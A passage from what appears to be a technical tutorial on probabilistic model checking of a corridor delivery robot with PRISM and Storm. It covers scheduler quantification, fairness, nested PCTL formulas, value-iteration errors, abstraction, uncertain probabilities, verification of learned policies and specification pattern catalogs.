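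Two claims that some scheduler meets a bound can both be true without any one scheduler meeting both bounds. For example, one scheduler may deliver with probability 0.99 and another may never collide, but no scheduler does both because the robot must risk a collision to deliver. PRISM's *Property Specification* describes multi-objective queries, written multi(…), which by default test whether a single scheduler meets all the listed bounds. Outside multi(…), a bound must hold under every scheduler, so wrapping two existing safety bounds in multi(…) weakens both.

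A multi-objective query can also maximize one probability subject to a bound on another. If the collision probability may be at most 0.005, the highest possible delivery probability at the door is 0.495. A scheduler achieves this by choosing at random at the start, going with probability 0.5 and otherwise waiting forever, which halves both the collision and delivery probabilities compared with always going.

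### Excluding endless waiting with fairness

An author can also keep the universal reading, rather than ask about the best scheduler, and add a *fairness* assumption to exclude schedulers that never choose some available action. In a common version, a scheduler is fair if, with probability 1, whenever a run visits a state infinitely often, it also takes each action available in that state infinitely often. A robot that waits forever visits the door infinitely often and never goes, so its scheduler isn't fair. Under every fair scheduler, the robot delivers with probability 0.99, so the assumption raises Pmin from 0 to 0.99 and makes P≥0.99 [F *delivered*] true. According to PRISM's *Other options*, the switch -fair applies such constraints to P properties of MDPs.

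Kwiatkowska and Parker use the example of components that run in parallel to explain why fairness is needed. If two programs share a processor, the MDP includes a scheduler under which one of them never runs, and nobody wants a counterexample that depends on that scheduler. An operating system gives grounds for ruling it out, but there may be no such grounds for the robot's own decisions. A learner that receives a large penalty for collisions may well learn to wait forever, and a fairness assumption would hide this failure.

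A fairness assumption also sets no deadline. A robot that waits a million steps before going satisfies it, so Pmin of delivering within twenty steps is still 0.

### A bound for each request and a bound for all of them

Because P⋈p [ψ] is a state formula, one P operator can appear inside another. *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) gives the example P≥0.92 [¬*illegal* U≤137 P=1 [G≤31 *goal*]]. This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.92, a run avoids illegal states until it reaches, within 137 steps, a state from which it stays in goal states for the next 31 steps with probability 1. As in CTL, the checker evaluates the inner formula first.

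Nesting is a natural way to write a service requirement. Suppose the robot must deliver within five steps of each request, with a probability of at least 0.95:

P≥1 [G (*request* → P≥0.95 [F≤5 *delivered*])]

Suppose the robot receives 20 requests in a shift and serves each one in time with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and *delivered* is true only at the moment of a handover. The formula is true because the probability of timely service is 0.98 at every request, which exceeds the bound of 0.95. However, the probability that the robot serves all 20 in time is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so at least one delivery is late in about a third of shifts.

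The check is correct. The inner P is evaluated separately in each state where a request arrives, regardless of what happened to earlier requests. The outer P≥1 means that every such state almost surely meets the bound, but it is easy to misread as requiring every delivery to succeed. An even worse robot would satisfy the formula. If each delivery were on time with probability exactly 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of a shift without a late parcel would be about 0.36.

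If the requirement covers the whole shift, the model needs a label *missed* that becomes true when the robot misses a deadline and stays true. The author can then write P≥0.95 [G ¬*missed*]. To meet this with 20 independent requests, the robot has to serve each on time with a probability of at least 0.9974. If each request fails with probability 0.02 but nothing is known about how the failures are related, the chance that all 20 succeed can be anywhere from 0.6, when no two failures occur in the same shift, to 0.98, when they all occur together, and the per-request formula doesn't distinguish these cases.

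For a robot that operates indefinitely, no per-request probability below 1 is enough to ensure that every request is served in time. At 0.98, the chance of serving all of 100 independent requests in time is about 0.13, and this chance tends to zero as the number of requests grows. The specification therefore has to include a period, such as a shift or a year, along with the probability.

In an MDP, the inner P also quantifies over all schedulers again from each state where a request arrives, including schedulers that don't fit the one that brought the robot there. A nested existential formula such as ¬P<0.95 [F≤5 *delivered*] is true in a state if some scheduler from there achieves delivery within five steps with probability at least 0.95, but different requests may need incompatible schedulers.

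### Deadlines and expected rewards

A step bound specifies how soon something must happen. In the first corridor model, a robot that waits at the occupied door for a clear corridor delivers within three steps with probability 0.8, within four with probability 0.96 and within five with probability 0.992. These are model steps, so "within four steps" sets a time limit in seconds only if someone has specified how long a step takes.

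Optimizing for a deadline can produce behavior that the author didn't intend. Without a deadline, the robot can deliver with probability 1 by waiting for a clear corridor. With a deadline of three steps, the highest delivery probability is 0.98, and the scheduler that achieves it is "wait one step, then go", which has a collision probability of 0.02. Going takes two steps, so after one wait the robot has no time to wait again, and entering an occupied corridor still gives it a 90 percent chance of delivering on time. A query used to generate a policy from a deadline therefore has to include the collision bound as well.

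An extension of PCTL uses the operator R to bound expected rewards. The specification writer attaches a *reward* to states or transitions, which may also represent a quantity consumed, such as time or energy. R≤5 [F *delivered*] requires that the expected reward accumulated before delivery be at most 5, and R≤5 [C≤100] puts the same bound on the expected reward accumulated over 100 steps. As with P, an upper bound on an MDP must hold even under the worst scheduler, and a tool can also compute the minimum and maximum expected reward.

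Kwiatkowska and Parker define the reward of a path that never reaches the target as infinite, so the expected reward is infinite whenever such paths have positive probability. In the one-door model, the robot that goes at once delivers in a single step in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it collides and never reaches the target. The expected time to delivery is therefore infinite even for this robot, and so is the minimum over all schedulers.

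When the expected time to delivery is infinite, changing the target to "delivered or collided" makes it finite, but the new target favors crashing. From the occupied door of the first corridor model, the shortest expected time to either outcome is 2 steps, which the robot achieves by going at once and colliding with probability 0.1. The shortest expected time to delivery alone is 3.25 steps. Schedulers that deliver with probability less than 1 have an infinite value there, so the robot has to wait for the person to leave. If some risk of collision is unavoidable, a separate bound on that risk or a reward over a fixed number of steps is a better repair than changing the target.

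### LTL formulas inside P

PCTL requires a P immediately before each temporal operator, so it can't directly express the probability that a robot keeps returning to its charger, written GF *charging* in LTL. PRISM and similar tools allow a whole LTL formula inside P, and the larger logic PCTL* contains both PCTL and LTL.

The method resembles the automaton search for ordinary LTL but needs a different kind of automaton. The Büchi automaton for "the robot sets off and never delivers" had to guess when to leave its first state, and a correct guess depended on the future. To compute a probability, the checker needs an automaton with exactly one run for each trace, so that the combination of model and automaton is still a Markov chain or an MDP with the same probabilities. Kwiatkowska and Parker use deterministic *Rabin automata*. Their acceptance condition is a list of pairs, and a run has to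 satisfy at least one pair by visiting some states only finitely often and others infinitely often. The checker then computes the probability of reaching a part of the combination where the run can stay forever while satisfying the condition. For an MDP this gives Pmax, and Pmin of ψ is 1 minus Pmax of ¬ψ.

Checking a PCTL formula takes time polynomial in the number of states and linear in the length of the formula. Checking an LTL formula on an MDP also takes time polynomial in the number of states, but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

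Probability also changes when an LTL formula and its branching counterpart agree. FG *parked* and AF AG *parked* differed on a three-state model in which the robot could stay at its base forever but was always free to leave. If that model is a Markov chain with a positive probability of leaving at each step, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1 and then parks permanently, so P≥1 [FG *parked*] and P≥1 [F P≥1 [G *parked*]] are both true. These two formulas agree on every finite Markov chain. If the robot chooses whether to leave, the model is an MDP and the formulas differ again, because a scheduler can keep the robot at its base forever.

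### Writing the formulas in PRISM and Storm

In both tools, a property is a line of text with labels in double quotation marks. In PRISM, the symbols for ¬, ∧, ∨ and → are !, &, | and =>. The results below are for the one-door model, with a reward of 1 for each step.

| Question | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does every scheduler deliver with probability at least 0.99? | `P>=0.99 [ F "delivered" ]` | false |
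| What is the lowest delivery probability? | `Pmin=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0 |
| What is the highest delivery probability? | `Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0.99 |
| What is the highest probability of a collision within 20 steps? | `Pmax=? [ F<=20 "collided" ]` | 0.01 |
| What is the shortest expected time to delivery? | `Rmin=? [ F "delivered" ]` | infinity |
| What is the highest probability of eventually never delivering? | `Pmax=? [ F G !"delivered" ]` | 1 |

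Storm's notation is close to PRISM's, and all six lines are valid in both. For a model in `corridor.nm`, the PRISM command is `prism corridor.nm -pf 'Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]'` and the Storm command is `storm --prism corridor.nm --prop 'Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]'`. Queries on a Markov chain use `P=?` because there are no schedulers to compare.

Some errors come from the notation. PRISM gives logical operators precedence over temporal ones, so `F "delivered" & F "charging"` means that the robot delivers and, at that moment or later, charges. To require both in either order, the author has to write `(F "delivered") & (F "charging")`.

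PRISM also evaluates a property only in the initial state by default. The line `"request" => P>=0.95 [ F<=5 "delivered" ]` therefore covers only a request at the start, like the LTL version without G. Wrapping it in `filter(forall, …)` applies it to every reachable state. Older versions of PRISM checked every state by default, so an unchanged properties file written for one of them can check fewer states in a newer version.

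Even the manual's example of weak until, W, contains an error. The explanation is correct, but the formula uses the ordinary until, U.

### How the tools compute Pmin and Pmax

Let *x*ₛ be the highest probability of reaching a target from state *s*. In a target state, *x*ₛ is 1, and in a state that can't reach the target, it is 0. Everywhere else, the best the scheduler can do is to pick the best action now and continue as well as possible:

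*x*ₛ = max over actions *a* of the sum, over next states *t*, of P(*s*, *a*, *t*) · *x*ₜ

where P(*s*, *a*, *t*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *t* under *a*. For Pmin, the maximum becomes a minimum. These are *fixed-point equations*, since the correct values stay the same when one puts them into the right-hand side.

A fixed point need not be unique. For Pmax of delivery, the one-door model gives *x* = max(*x*, 0.99), where the first term stands for waiting. Every number from 0.99 to 1 solves this equation, and the correct value is the smallest, 0.99. For Pmin, the equation is *x* = min(*x*, 0.99), which every number from 0 to 0.99 solves. Before solving for Pmin, checkers search the model's graph for all states where the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Here the robot can avoid delivery by waiting forever, so the checker sets *x* to 0. Kwiatkowska and Parker state that the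 equations for Pmin have a unique solution once the checker has fixed these values.

Three methods are commonly used to solve the equations. *Linear programming* turns them into inequalities and optimizes subject to those constraints. *Policy iteration* computes the values for one scheduler, improves its choices and repeats until they stop changing. *Value iteration*, the usual default, starts with 0 for every state whose value isn't yet known and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations.

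In the first corridor model, value iteration computes *c* and *o*, the highest collision probabilities at the clear and the occupied door. They satisfy *c* = max(0, 0.8*c* + 0.2*o*) and *o* = max(0.1, 0.8*c* + 0.2*o*), where the first term in each maximum is for going and the second is for waiting. The iteration sets *o* to 0.1, and *c* then rises through 0.02, 0.036 and 0.0488 toward 0.1. The worst scheduler waits at the clear door until somebody appears and then goes.

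### Why the computed number can be wrong

Value iteration usually approaches the correct value without reaching it, so the program needs a stopping rule. The common rule is to stop when one round changes no value by more than a tolerance ε. This doesn't guarantee that the result is close to the correct value, because many small changes may still follow.

In the corridor model with a tolerance of 0.01, *c* continues to 0.0590 and then 0.0672. The last change is 0.0082, so the program stops and reports 0.067. The correct value is 0.1, so the error is more than three times the tolerance. If a person enters a clear corridor with a probability of only one in a million per step and the absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the first change in *c* is 10⁻⁷, so the program stops there and reports a collision risk of one in ten million. The correct value is still 0.1, because the worst scheduler can wait until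 somebody appears.

Value iteration that starts from 0 approaches the correct value from below, so stopping early underestimates the probability. This is cautious for a delivery requirement such as P≥0.99 but dangerous for a limit on collisions, since the checker may accept a system that breaks the limit. A shield that compares a computed collision risk with a threshold can make the same mistake.

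The problem also occurs in practice. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tested a 41-state MDP based on an example by Haddad and Monmege. The correct probability was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0. That model was artificial, but a simplified model of an error handler gave 0.328597 with value iteration and 0.687089 with a sound method. The errors were much smaller on PRISM's standard benchmarks. With an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 67 of 294 results missed that precision, but none was off by more than 0.01. The usual rule is therefore adequate for most models, but users can't tell from its output which models are exceptions.

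PRISM's *Solution methods and options* still lists value iteration as the default for MDPs. The iteration stops when values change by less than 10⁻⁶ of their size between successive rounds, and PRISM reports an error if this hasn't happened after 10,000 rounds. With these defaults, the corridor with the rare visitor would produce that error, which at least alerts the user.

*Interval iteration* replaces the stopping rule with one that guarantees accuracy. It runs two iterations, one starting from 0 and one from 1, so that the correct value always lies between them, and stops when the gap is small enough. The `-ii` switch enables it in PRISM. Baier and colleagues found that the added running time was generally modest.

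The upper iteration can get stuck when the equations have several solutions. In the one-door model, it starts at 1 and stays there because every round computes max(1, 0.99) = 1. The cause is an *end component*, a set of states in which a scheduler can keep the run forever. Merging each end component into a single state before computing Pmax fixes this. In the first corridor model, the two door states form an end component because a robot can keep moving between them by waiting. The merged state has two exits, with collision probabilities of 0 and 0.1, and both iterations reach 0.1 within a few rounds. Merging doesn't change the answer, since a waiting robot eventually visits both door states and can leave from either.

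Later methods find the upper bound with less computation. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes it during the run instead of starting from 1. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and checks whether it is valid. If the check fails, it iterates further and guesses again, so a difficult model may need many attempts.

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic rounds results. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) rounds the lower values down and the upper values up so that the interval contains the correct value. A state counts as satisfying a bound only if every number in the interval does. The implementation can still contain programming errors. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025)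 reports that an existing checker's interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. It presents an implementation of interval iteration with a machine-checked proof of correctness, which it describes as the first for a sound algorithm of this kind.

Even a very narrow interval around the correct value usually can't show whether a property holds if the property's bound equals that value. For example, Pmax at the door is exactly 0.99, so an interval around it usually contains numbers on both sides of the bound in P<0.99 [F *delivered*]. PRISM (with -exact) and Storm (with --exact) can compute with exact fractions instead, though this takes longer on large models. If a verdict depends on the difference between 0.99 and 0.9900001, it also matters whether anyone knows the model's probabilities that precisely.

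## Building the Markov model that the formula is checked against

Even when a checker computes in exact fractions, its result applies only to the model it is given. Several choices made in building that model can reverse the verdict on a correct formula.

### Variables, steps and choices

A variable belongs in the model if a formula mentions it or if it affects something a formula mentions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The model tracks the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the last throw of the die. It leaves out the basket and the number of players because neither affects who wins. The full game still has 22,469 states. The corridor robot's model needs only two variables, the robot's position and whether a person is in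 the corridor.

Each variable also needs a range. Konur (2014), in *Towards Light-Weight Probabilistic Model Checking*, warns that needlessly wide ranges quickly produce huge models, and proposes simulating the model to find tighter ranges. This is risky for safety work because simulated runs seldom contain rare events, so a range taken from them may exclude the state in which the failure happens.

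The author next decides how long a step lasts, since the model measures time only in steps. Suppose a step is one second, and in each step a person enters an empty corridor with probability 0.1 and leaves an occupied one with probability 0.3. If the author later switches to half-second steps, these probabilities become about 0.056 and 0.169. They are slightly more than half the old values because a person can enter in one half-second and leave in the next. A deadline of 20 steps also has to become 40, and the tool won't report an error if the old numbers are left in.

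The author then decides which uncertainties get a probability and which remain open choices. The robot's decision to go or wait stays open, so that the check covers every policy. Assigning probabilities to the person's movements assumes that somebody has measured those probabilities and that people behave the same way whatever the robot does. Leaving the movements open avoids both assumptions but weakens the results. For example, if a robot waits for a clear corridor and then goes, with a 0.01 chance of a collision, its collision probability is at most 0.01 in both models. It delivers with probability 0.99 under the probabilities above, but if the person's movements are open, the lowest delivery probability is 0, because the person may never leave.

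If the model leaves both the robot's and the person's choices nondeterministic, Pmax of delivery is the probability of delivery when the person cooperates with the robot. EF *delivered* in CTL has the same weakness. To model the robot and the person as opponents, the author needs a stochastic game, in which each controls its own choices.

### The corridor in PRISM

In the model below, waiting is safe. Going takes one step and causes a collision with probability 0.01 if the corridor is empty and 0.2 if it is occupied. The 0.01 can represent people who enter the corridor after the robot has set off. The first corridor model left them out.

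```
mdp

module robot
  pos : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = at the door, 1 = delivered, 2 = collided
  [wait] pos=0           -> true;
  [go]   pos=0 & !person -> 0.99:(pos'=1) + 0.01:(pos'=2);
  [go]   pos=0 & person  -> 0.8:(pos'=1) + 0.2:(pos'=2);
  [done] pos>0           -> true;
endmodule

module corridor
  person : bool init true;
  [wait] !person -> 0.1:(person'=true) + 0.9:(person'=false);
  [wait] person  -> 0.3:(person'=false) + 0.7:(person'=true);
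  [go]   !person -> 0.1:(person'=true) + 0.9:(person'=false);
  [go]   person  -> 0.3:(person'=false) + 0.7:(person'=true);
endmodule

label "delivered" = pos=1;
label "collided"  = pos=2;
```

Each line with an arrow is a *command*. It has an action name in square brackets, a condition called the *guard*, and the possible updates with their probabilities. An apostrophe marks a variable's next value, and `true` after the arrow means nothing changes.

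The two modules describe the agent and its environment, and PRISM combines them through the action names. If a name occurs in both modules, both must take that action together, and PRISM multiplies their probabilities. If the robot goes from the door while the person is in the corridor, the probability that it collides and the person stays there is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The action `done` occurs only in the robot's module, so the robot takes it alone.

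The `done` command lets a finished run repeat its last state. Without it, the final states would be *deadlocks*, states with no available action. According to the PRISM manual, PRISM by default gives each deadlock a step back to itself and prints a warning. Omitting `done` would therefore not change the results here, but the modeler would get used to a warning that could later indicate a real mistake.

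### Two mistakes that produce no warning

Suppose the author forgets the last command of the corridor module, which handles `go` when a person is present. Both modules still contain `go`, so the robot can take it only when the corridor module can too, which is now only when the corridor is empty. The robot in this model therefore can't enter an occupied corridor. The model has no deadlock, because the robot can still wait.

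The second mistake is leaving a label unchanged after renumbering the positions. An earlier version of the model had a separate position for crossing, and collisions were position 3. The author still has the label as `pos=3`, which is never true in the new model.

| Query | Correct model | Missing command | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Pmax=? [ F "collided" ]` | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| `P<=0.05 [ F "collided" ]` | false | true | true |
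| `Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both mistakes turn a failed safety check into a passed one, and the delivery query does not reveal either one. The number of states also stays at six, although the missing command reduces the number of transitions from 16 to 12. Deleting *both* `go` commands from the corridor module, however, would leave these results correct. The name would then occur only in the robot's module, so the corridor module could not block the robot's move.

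PRISM catches some mistakes. According to its *Commands* page, it flags a command whose probabilities don't add up to one. But a model can pass all such checks and still describe the wrong system.

Volk and colleagues recommend inspecting a model by simulation and visualization before checking anything. PRISM's simulator lists the actions available in the current state and shows which labels are true there. In the model with the missing command, it lists only `wait` at the occupied door, which should make the author suspicious. Reading random runs is less reliable, because it is hard to notice an event that never occurs. The query `E [ F (pos=0 & person & (X pos>0)) ]` checks directly whether any run sets off from the occupied door. It is true of the correct model and false of the faulty one. To check the label, use of `filter(count, "collided")` gives the number of states where it is true,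 which should be 2 but is 0.

Simulation is a poor way to estimate probabilities in an MDP. PRISM allows it, with a warning, but resolves each nondeterministic choice at random with equal probabilities. For the corridor, this gives a collision probability of about 0.159, which is the risk for a robot that chooses at random at the door, while the risk under the worst scheduler is 0.2. Replacing the keyword `mdp` with `dtmc`, for a Markov chain, makes ordinary model checking resolve the choices in the same way.

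### What an abstraction has to preserve

Every model leaves things out, so a verdict about the model carries over to the real robot only under certain conditions. The conditions are strictest when the probabilities must stay exactly the same. The modeler may then merge two states only if they have the same labels and, for every action, the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. This relation is called a *bisimulation*. In the corridor model, the two delivered states can be merged, and so can the two collided states, unless a formula mentions the person after the robot has finished. Volk and colleagues report that Storm's automatic version of this reduction removes 95 percent of the orchard model's states.

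No tool can compute such a relation between a program and a physical robot, but a weaker, one-sided relation is often enough. For LTL, the model only has to include every trace the robot can produce, written in terms of the labels. LTL formulas that hold for the model then also hold for the robot, just as they still hold when engineers block some of its actions. As before, a CTL formula with E may hold for the model but not for the robot. If the model has extra traces, it may also violate a formula in ways the real robot can't. For probabilities, some scheduler of the model must reproduce the robot's behavior, including its probabilities. The model's Pmax is then at least as high as the real probability, so an upper bound on the model's collision probability also holds for the robot.

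Averaging breaks this condition. In the long run, a person is in the corridor a quarter of the time, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. Someone who drops the variable `person` might give `go` a single collision probability of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575. The smaller model then satisfies P≤0.1 [F *collided*], but a real robot that sets off whenever somebody is there collides with probability 0.2, twice the bound. A sound abstraction keeps a nondeterministic choice between collision probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2, so its Pmax is 0.2, as in the full model.

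An abstraction may also compress time, such as by turning ten seconds of driving into one step. This changes the meaning of X and of every step bound, and the model must still represent any collision that occurs during those ten seconds.

### When the agent can't see the state

A scheduler of an MDP bases its choices on the exact state, including facts that the robot's sensors may miss. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the scheduler receives only observations, and several states can produce the same one. A PRISM model of a POMDP starts with `pomdp` instead of `mdp` and lists the observable variables. For a robot that can't see into the corridor, the list is `observables pos endobservables`.

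This robot can't wait for the corridor to clear because it can't tell when that happens. As it waits, the probability that somebody is inside approaches 0.25. Its delivery probability approaches 0.9425 but never reaches it, whereas a robot with perfect sight achieves 0.99. Its collision risk approaches 0.0575, so that average, although wrong for the sighted robot, is a good approximation for a blind robot that has waited a long time.

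A bound that holds for every scheduler of the MDP also holds for a robot with poor sensors, because every strategy the robot can follow is one of those schedulers. But if the delivery succeeds with probability 0.99 under *some* scheduler, the robot may not be able to achieve that probability, because the scheduler may depend on information the robot lacks.

Checking POMDPs is also much harder. Volk and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, so tools compute lower and upper bounds on the answer. In a version of the orchard game where someone secretly steals fruit before the start, the best winning probability is about 0.660, compared with 0.666 for a player who can see the trees. For POMDPs, PRISM supports neither step bounds nor nested P operators, so a requirement with a deadline needs a step counter in the model.

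### Probabilities estimated from data

The numbers in the corridor model are invented. A real project would estimate them from trials, and small failure probabilities take many trials. One general formula, which PRISM uses to decide how many runs to simulate, is

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With N independent runs, the probability that the estimate differs from the true probability by more than ε is less than δ. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, N is 18,445. For an error of at most 0.001, which is still a tenth of the robot's collision risk in an empty corridor, N is about 1.84 million.

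Showing that a risk is below a limit takes fewer trials, provided nothing goes wrong. If the true collision probability were 0.01 or more, 299 crossings without a collision would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So 299 collision-free crossings show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 0.01. If one crossing ends in a collision, the robot needs 473 crossings in total to show the same. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million crossings without a collision.

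Running three million crossings in a simulator is easy, but the results only estimate the simulator's own probabilities. If a probability is 0.01 in the model and 0.03 in the real corridor, more simulated runs will only bring the estimate closer to 0.01. The formulas also assume independent trials under unchanging conditions, so crossings recorded on quiet weekday mornings provide little evidence about visiting hours.

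Suppose the robot collides 3 times in 300 crossings of an empty corridor. The best single estimate of the collision probability is 0.01, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.029. An *interval MDP* keeps this whole range in the model. The checker then varies both the scheduler and the values within the intervals, so the query has to specify whether to maximize or minimize over each. In PRISM, `Pmaxmin=? [ F "delivered" ]` computes the probability of delivery under the best scheduler and the worst values, which is 0.971. The model therefore fails a requirement to deliver with probability at least 0.98, although it would pass with the single estimate.

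The shorter query `Pmax=?` can mislead anyone who adds intervals to an existing model, because PRISM applies the single "max" to both the scheduler and the intervals. The result is the worst case for collisions, as a safety check requires, but the best case for deliveries, 0.998.

Small uncertainties in probabilities can have large effects because they accumulate over a run. Volk and colleagues replace each die probability of 1/6 in the orchard game with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The best winning probability is 0.63 with exact values. It falls to 0.43 if the die is as unfavorable as the intervals allow, and rises to 0.80 if the die is as favorable as they allow. This difference is much larger than the one the player's strategy makes.

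Part of that spread may be artificial, because intervals allow the same unknown number to take different values in different states, whereas a real die has one bias throughout the game. *Parametric* model checking treats such a number as a single unknown and gives the result as a formula in that unknown. For example, if a person leaves the corridor with an unknown probability *y*, a robot that waits one step and then goes collides with probability 0.2 − 0.19*y*. These formulas grow fast, however, and Volk and colleagues call the one for a 90-state version of the orchard "already very large".

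*Robust MDPs* generalize interval MDPs by allowing any set of possible distributions for each state and action. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) describe them as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks the probabilities. They learn the sets from sampled transitions so that, with a chosen confidence, all the sets at once contain the true probabilities. A safety bound that holds against the adversary then holds in the real environment with at least that confidence, provided the states and samples are adequate. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates of the probabilities could violate the required safety level.

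The confidence level must apply to all the intervals together. The corridor has four unknown probabilities. If each has a separate 95 percent interval, the guaranteed confidence that all four intervals are right is only 80 percent. To reach 95 percent for the whole model this way, each interval needs 98.75 percent confidence, which makes it wider. A model with thousands of estimated transitions needs far more data.

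### Checking a trained policy

Reinforcement learning produces one particular policy, often a neural network. Its owner usually wants to know how that policy behaves, which is a narrower question than what the worst scheduler could do. Combining the policy with the MDP removes all open choices and leaves a Markov chain. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives the general rule, under which the probability of moving from one state to another is a sum over the actions:

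P(*s*, *t*) = sum over actions *a* of π(*a* | *s*) · P(*s*, *a*, *t*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy picks *a* in state *s*.

COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, builds this chain one state at a time. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), the tool starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to. Storm then checks the resulting chain. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to policies for treating patients. There, the learned policy can be compared with Pmax of survival on the full MDP, which is the highest probability of survival any policy could achieve in the model.

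One action per state is enough for a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, but many learned policies choose actions at random and need the weighted sum in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). Suppose a trained corridor robot always goes when the corridor is clear and, when it is occupied, waits at the door with probability 0.95 and goes with probability 0.05. In a chain built from its most likely actions, the robot never enters an occupied corridor, and the collision probability is 0.01. In the chain built from the weighted sum, the collision probability is about 0.038, because the robot has another 0.05 chance of going at every step it spends waiting.

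The policy must also be *memoryless*, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same construction with a language model as the policy and describes each state by a list of integer features. An agent that also reads its earlier conversation fits only if the state includes that history, which multiplies the number of states. A policy that takes camera images needs a component that turns a model state such as `person=true` into an image, and the result of the check then depends on whether those images resemble real ones.

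The method queries the policy once for each reachable state, so the number of reachable states limits the method. A million queries run one after another take just under three hours at 10 milliseconds each and more than eleven days at one second each. Storm can store the orchard game's 44,954 transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes, but this doesn't reduce the number of queries when a tool queries the policy separately for each state.

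Once the chain exists, checking other properties of the same policy takes little extra work. Volk and colleagues took the policy that is best at winning the orchard game and found that it collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy aimed only at collecting cherries. For a robot, the same method can show how a policy trained for fast delivery affects the collision risk. Any further training changes the policy, so the chain must be built and checked again.

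## Catalogs of specification patterns and whether they help

A requirement that sounds simple may need a long formula. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) give the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. In LTL, this takes five nested untils. They suspected that most requirements fall into a few recurring kinds, and they published a catalog of templates for these. Someone writing a specification finds the template that matches the requirement, copies its formula in their tool's notation, and fills in the propositions.

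### Patterns and scopes

Each template combines a *pattern*, which defines what must happen, with a *scope*, which defines the part of the run the pattern applies to. The table lists the five basic patterns. Its formulas apply to the whole run and come from the catalog's web page, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*.

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of P | G ¬P | The robot never collides |
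| Universality of P | G P | The battery is always sufficient |
| Existence of P | F P | The robot delivers at some point |
| S precedes P | ¬P W S | The robot doesn't set off before it has permission |
| S responds to P | G(P → F S) | Every request leads to a delivery |

The catalog also has a pattern for "at most *k* times", which covers the elevator, and versions of precedence and response for sequences of events. Each pattern comes with five scopes:

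- *Globally* covers the whole run.
- *Before R* covers the run up to the first R.
- *After Q* covers the run from the first Q onward.
- *Between Q and R* covers every stretch from a Q to the next R.
- *After Q until R* covers the same stretches and also a final one that starts with Q and never reaches an R.

A stretch includes the position where it starts but not the position where it ends.

### The response formula between two events

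Suppose the delivery robot must serve every request before the end of the shift in which it arrives. This is a response with the scope "between". Let *start* and *end* be true at the first step of a shift and at its close, and let *delivered* be true only at the moment of a handover. The catalog's template then gives

G((*start* ∧ ¬*end* ∧ F *end*) → ((*request* → (¬*end* U (*delivered* ∧ ¬*end*))) U *end*))

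The outer G applies the rule to every shift. The condition *start* ∧ ¬*end* ∧ F *end* is true at any step where a shift starts and will end later, and ¬*end* excludes shifts that start and end in the same step. The last part, U *end*, requires the bracketed formula before it to hold at every step from the start of the shift up to, but not including, its end.

At each of these positions, the requirement is *request* → (¬*end* U (*delivered* ∧ ¬*end*)). If there is a request, a delivery must follow, and the shift must not end before the delivery or in the same step. Someone working without the template might write *request* → F *delivered*. But if a request arrives at position 3, the shift ends at position 5 and the robot delivers at position 6, the run satisfies this shorter formula, because F allows the delivery to come after the shift ends. The run violates the template's formula, as it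 should.

For "after *start* until *end*", the template omits F *end* from the condition and replaces the last U with W. The robot then has to serve its requests even in a shift that never ends.

### Mistakes in the templates

Anyone who copies a formula from the catalog also copies any mistake in it. The catalog has a template for a request that must lead to two events in order, such as a pickup and later a delivery. Its global version is G(*request* → F(*pickup* ∧ X F *delivered*)). On the web page, the version for the scope "after Q" lacks the first F, so it requires the pickup to happen in the same step as the request.

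The published versions of the catalog also differ on precedence. Dwyer and colleagues state that their formulas require S to occur strictly before P, but the web page's formula, ¬P W S, is also true if both first occur in the same step. If S is permission and P is setting off, that formula allows the robot to set off in the same step that permission arrives.

Tools that generate formulas from patterns can introduce errors. A bug report from the German research institute fortiss, *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019), describes a tool that wrote F P where the catalog has F R, with P as the property and R as the event that ends the scope. For "the warning light is on at all times before the robot leaves the corridor", the tool would produce F *light* → (*light* U *leaves*) instead of F *leaves* → (*light* U *leaves*). If the robot later leaves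 the corridor but the light never comes on, the run breaks the requirement, yet the generated formula is true because F *light* is false.

### How many specifications the catalog covers

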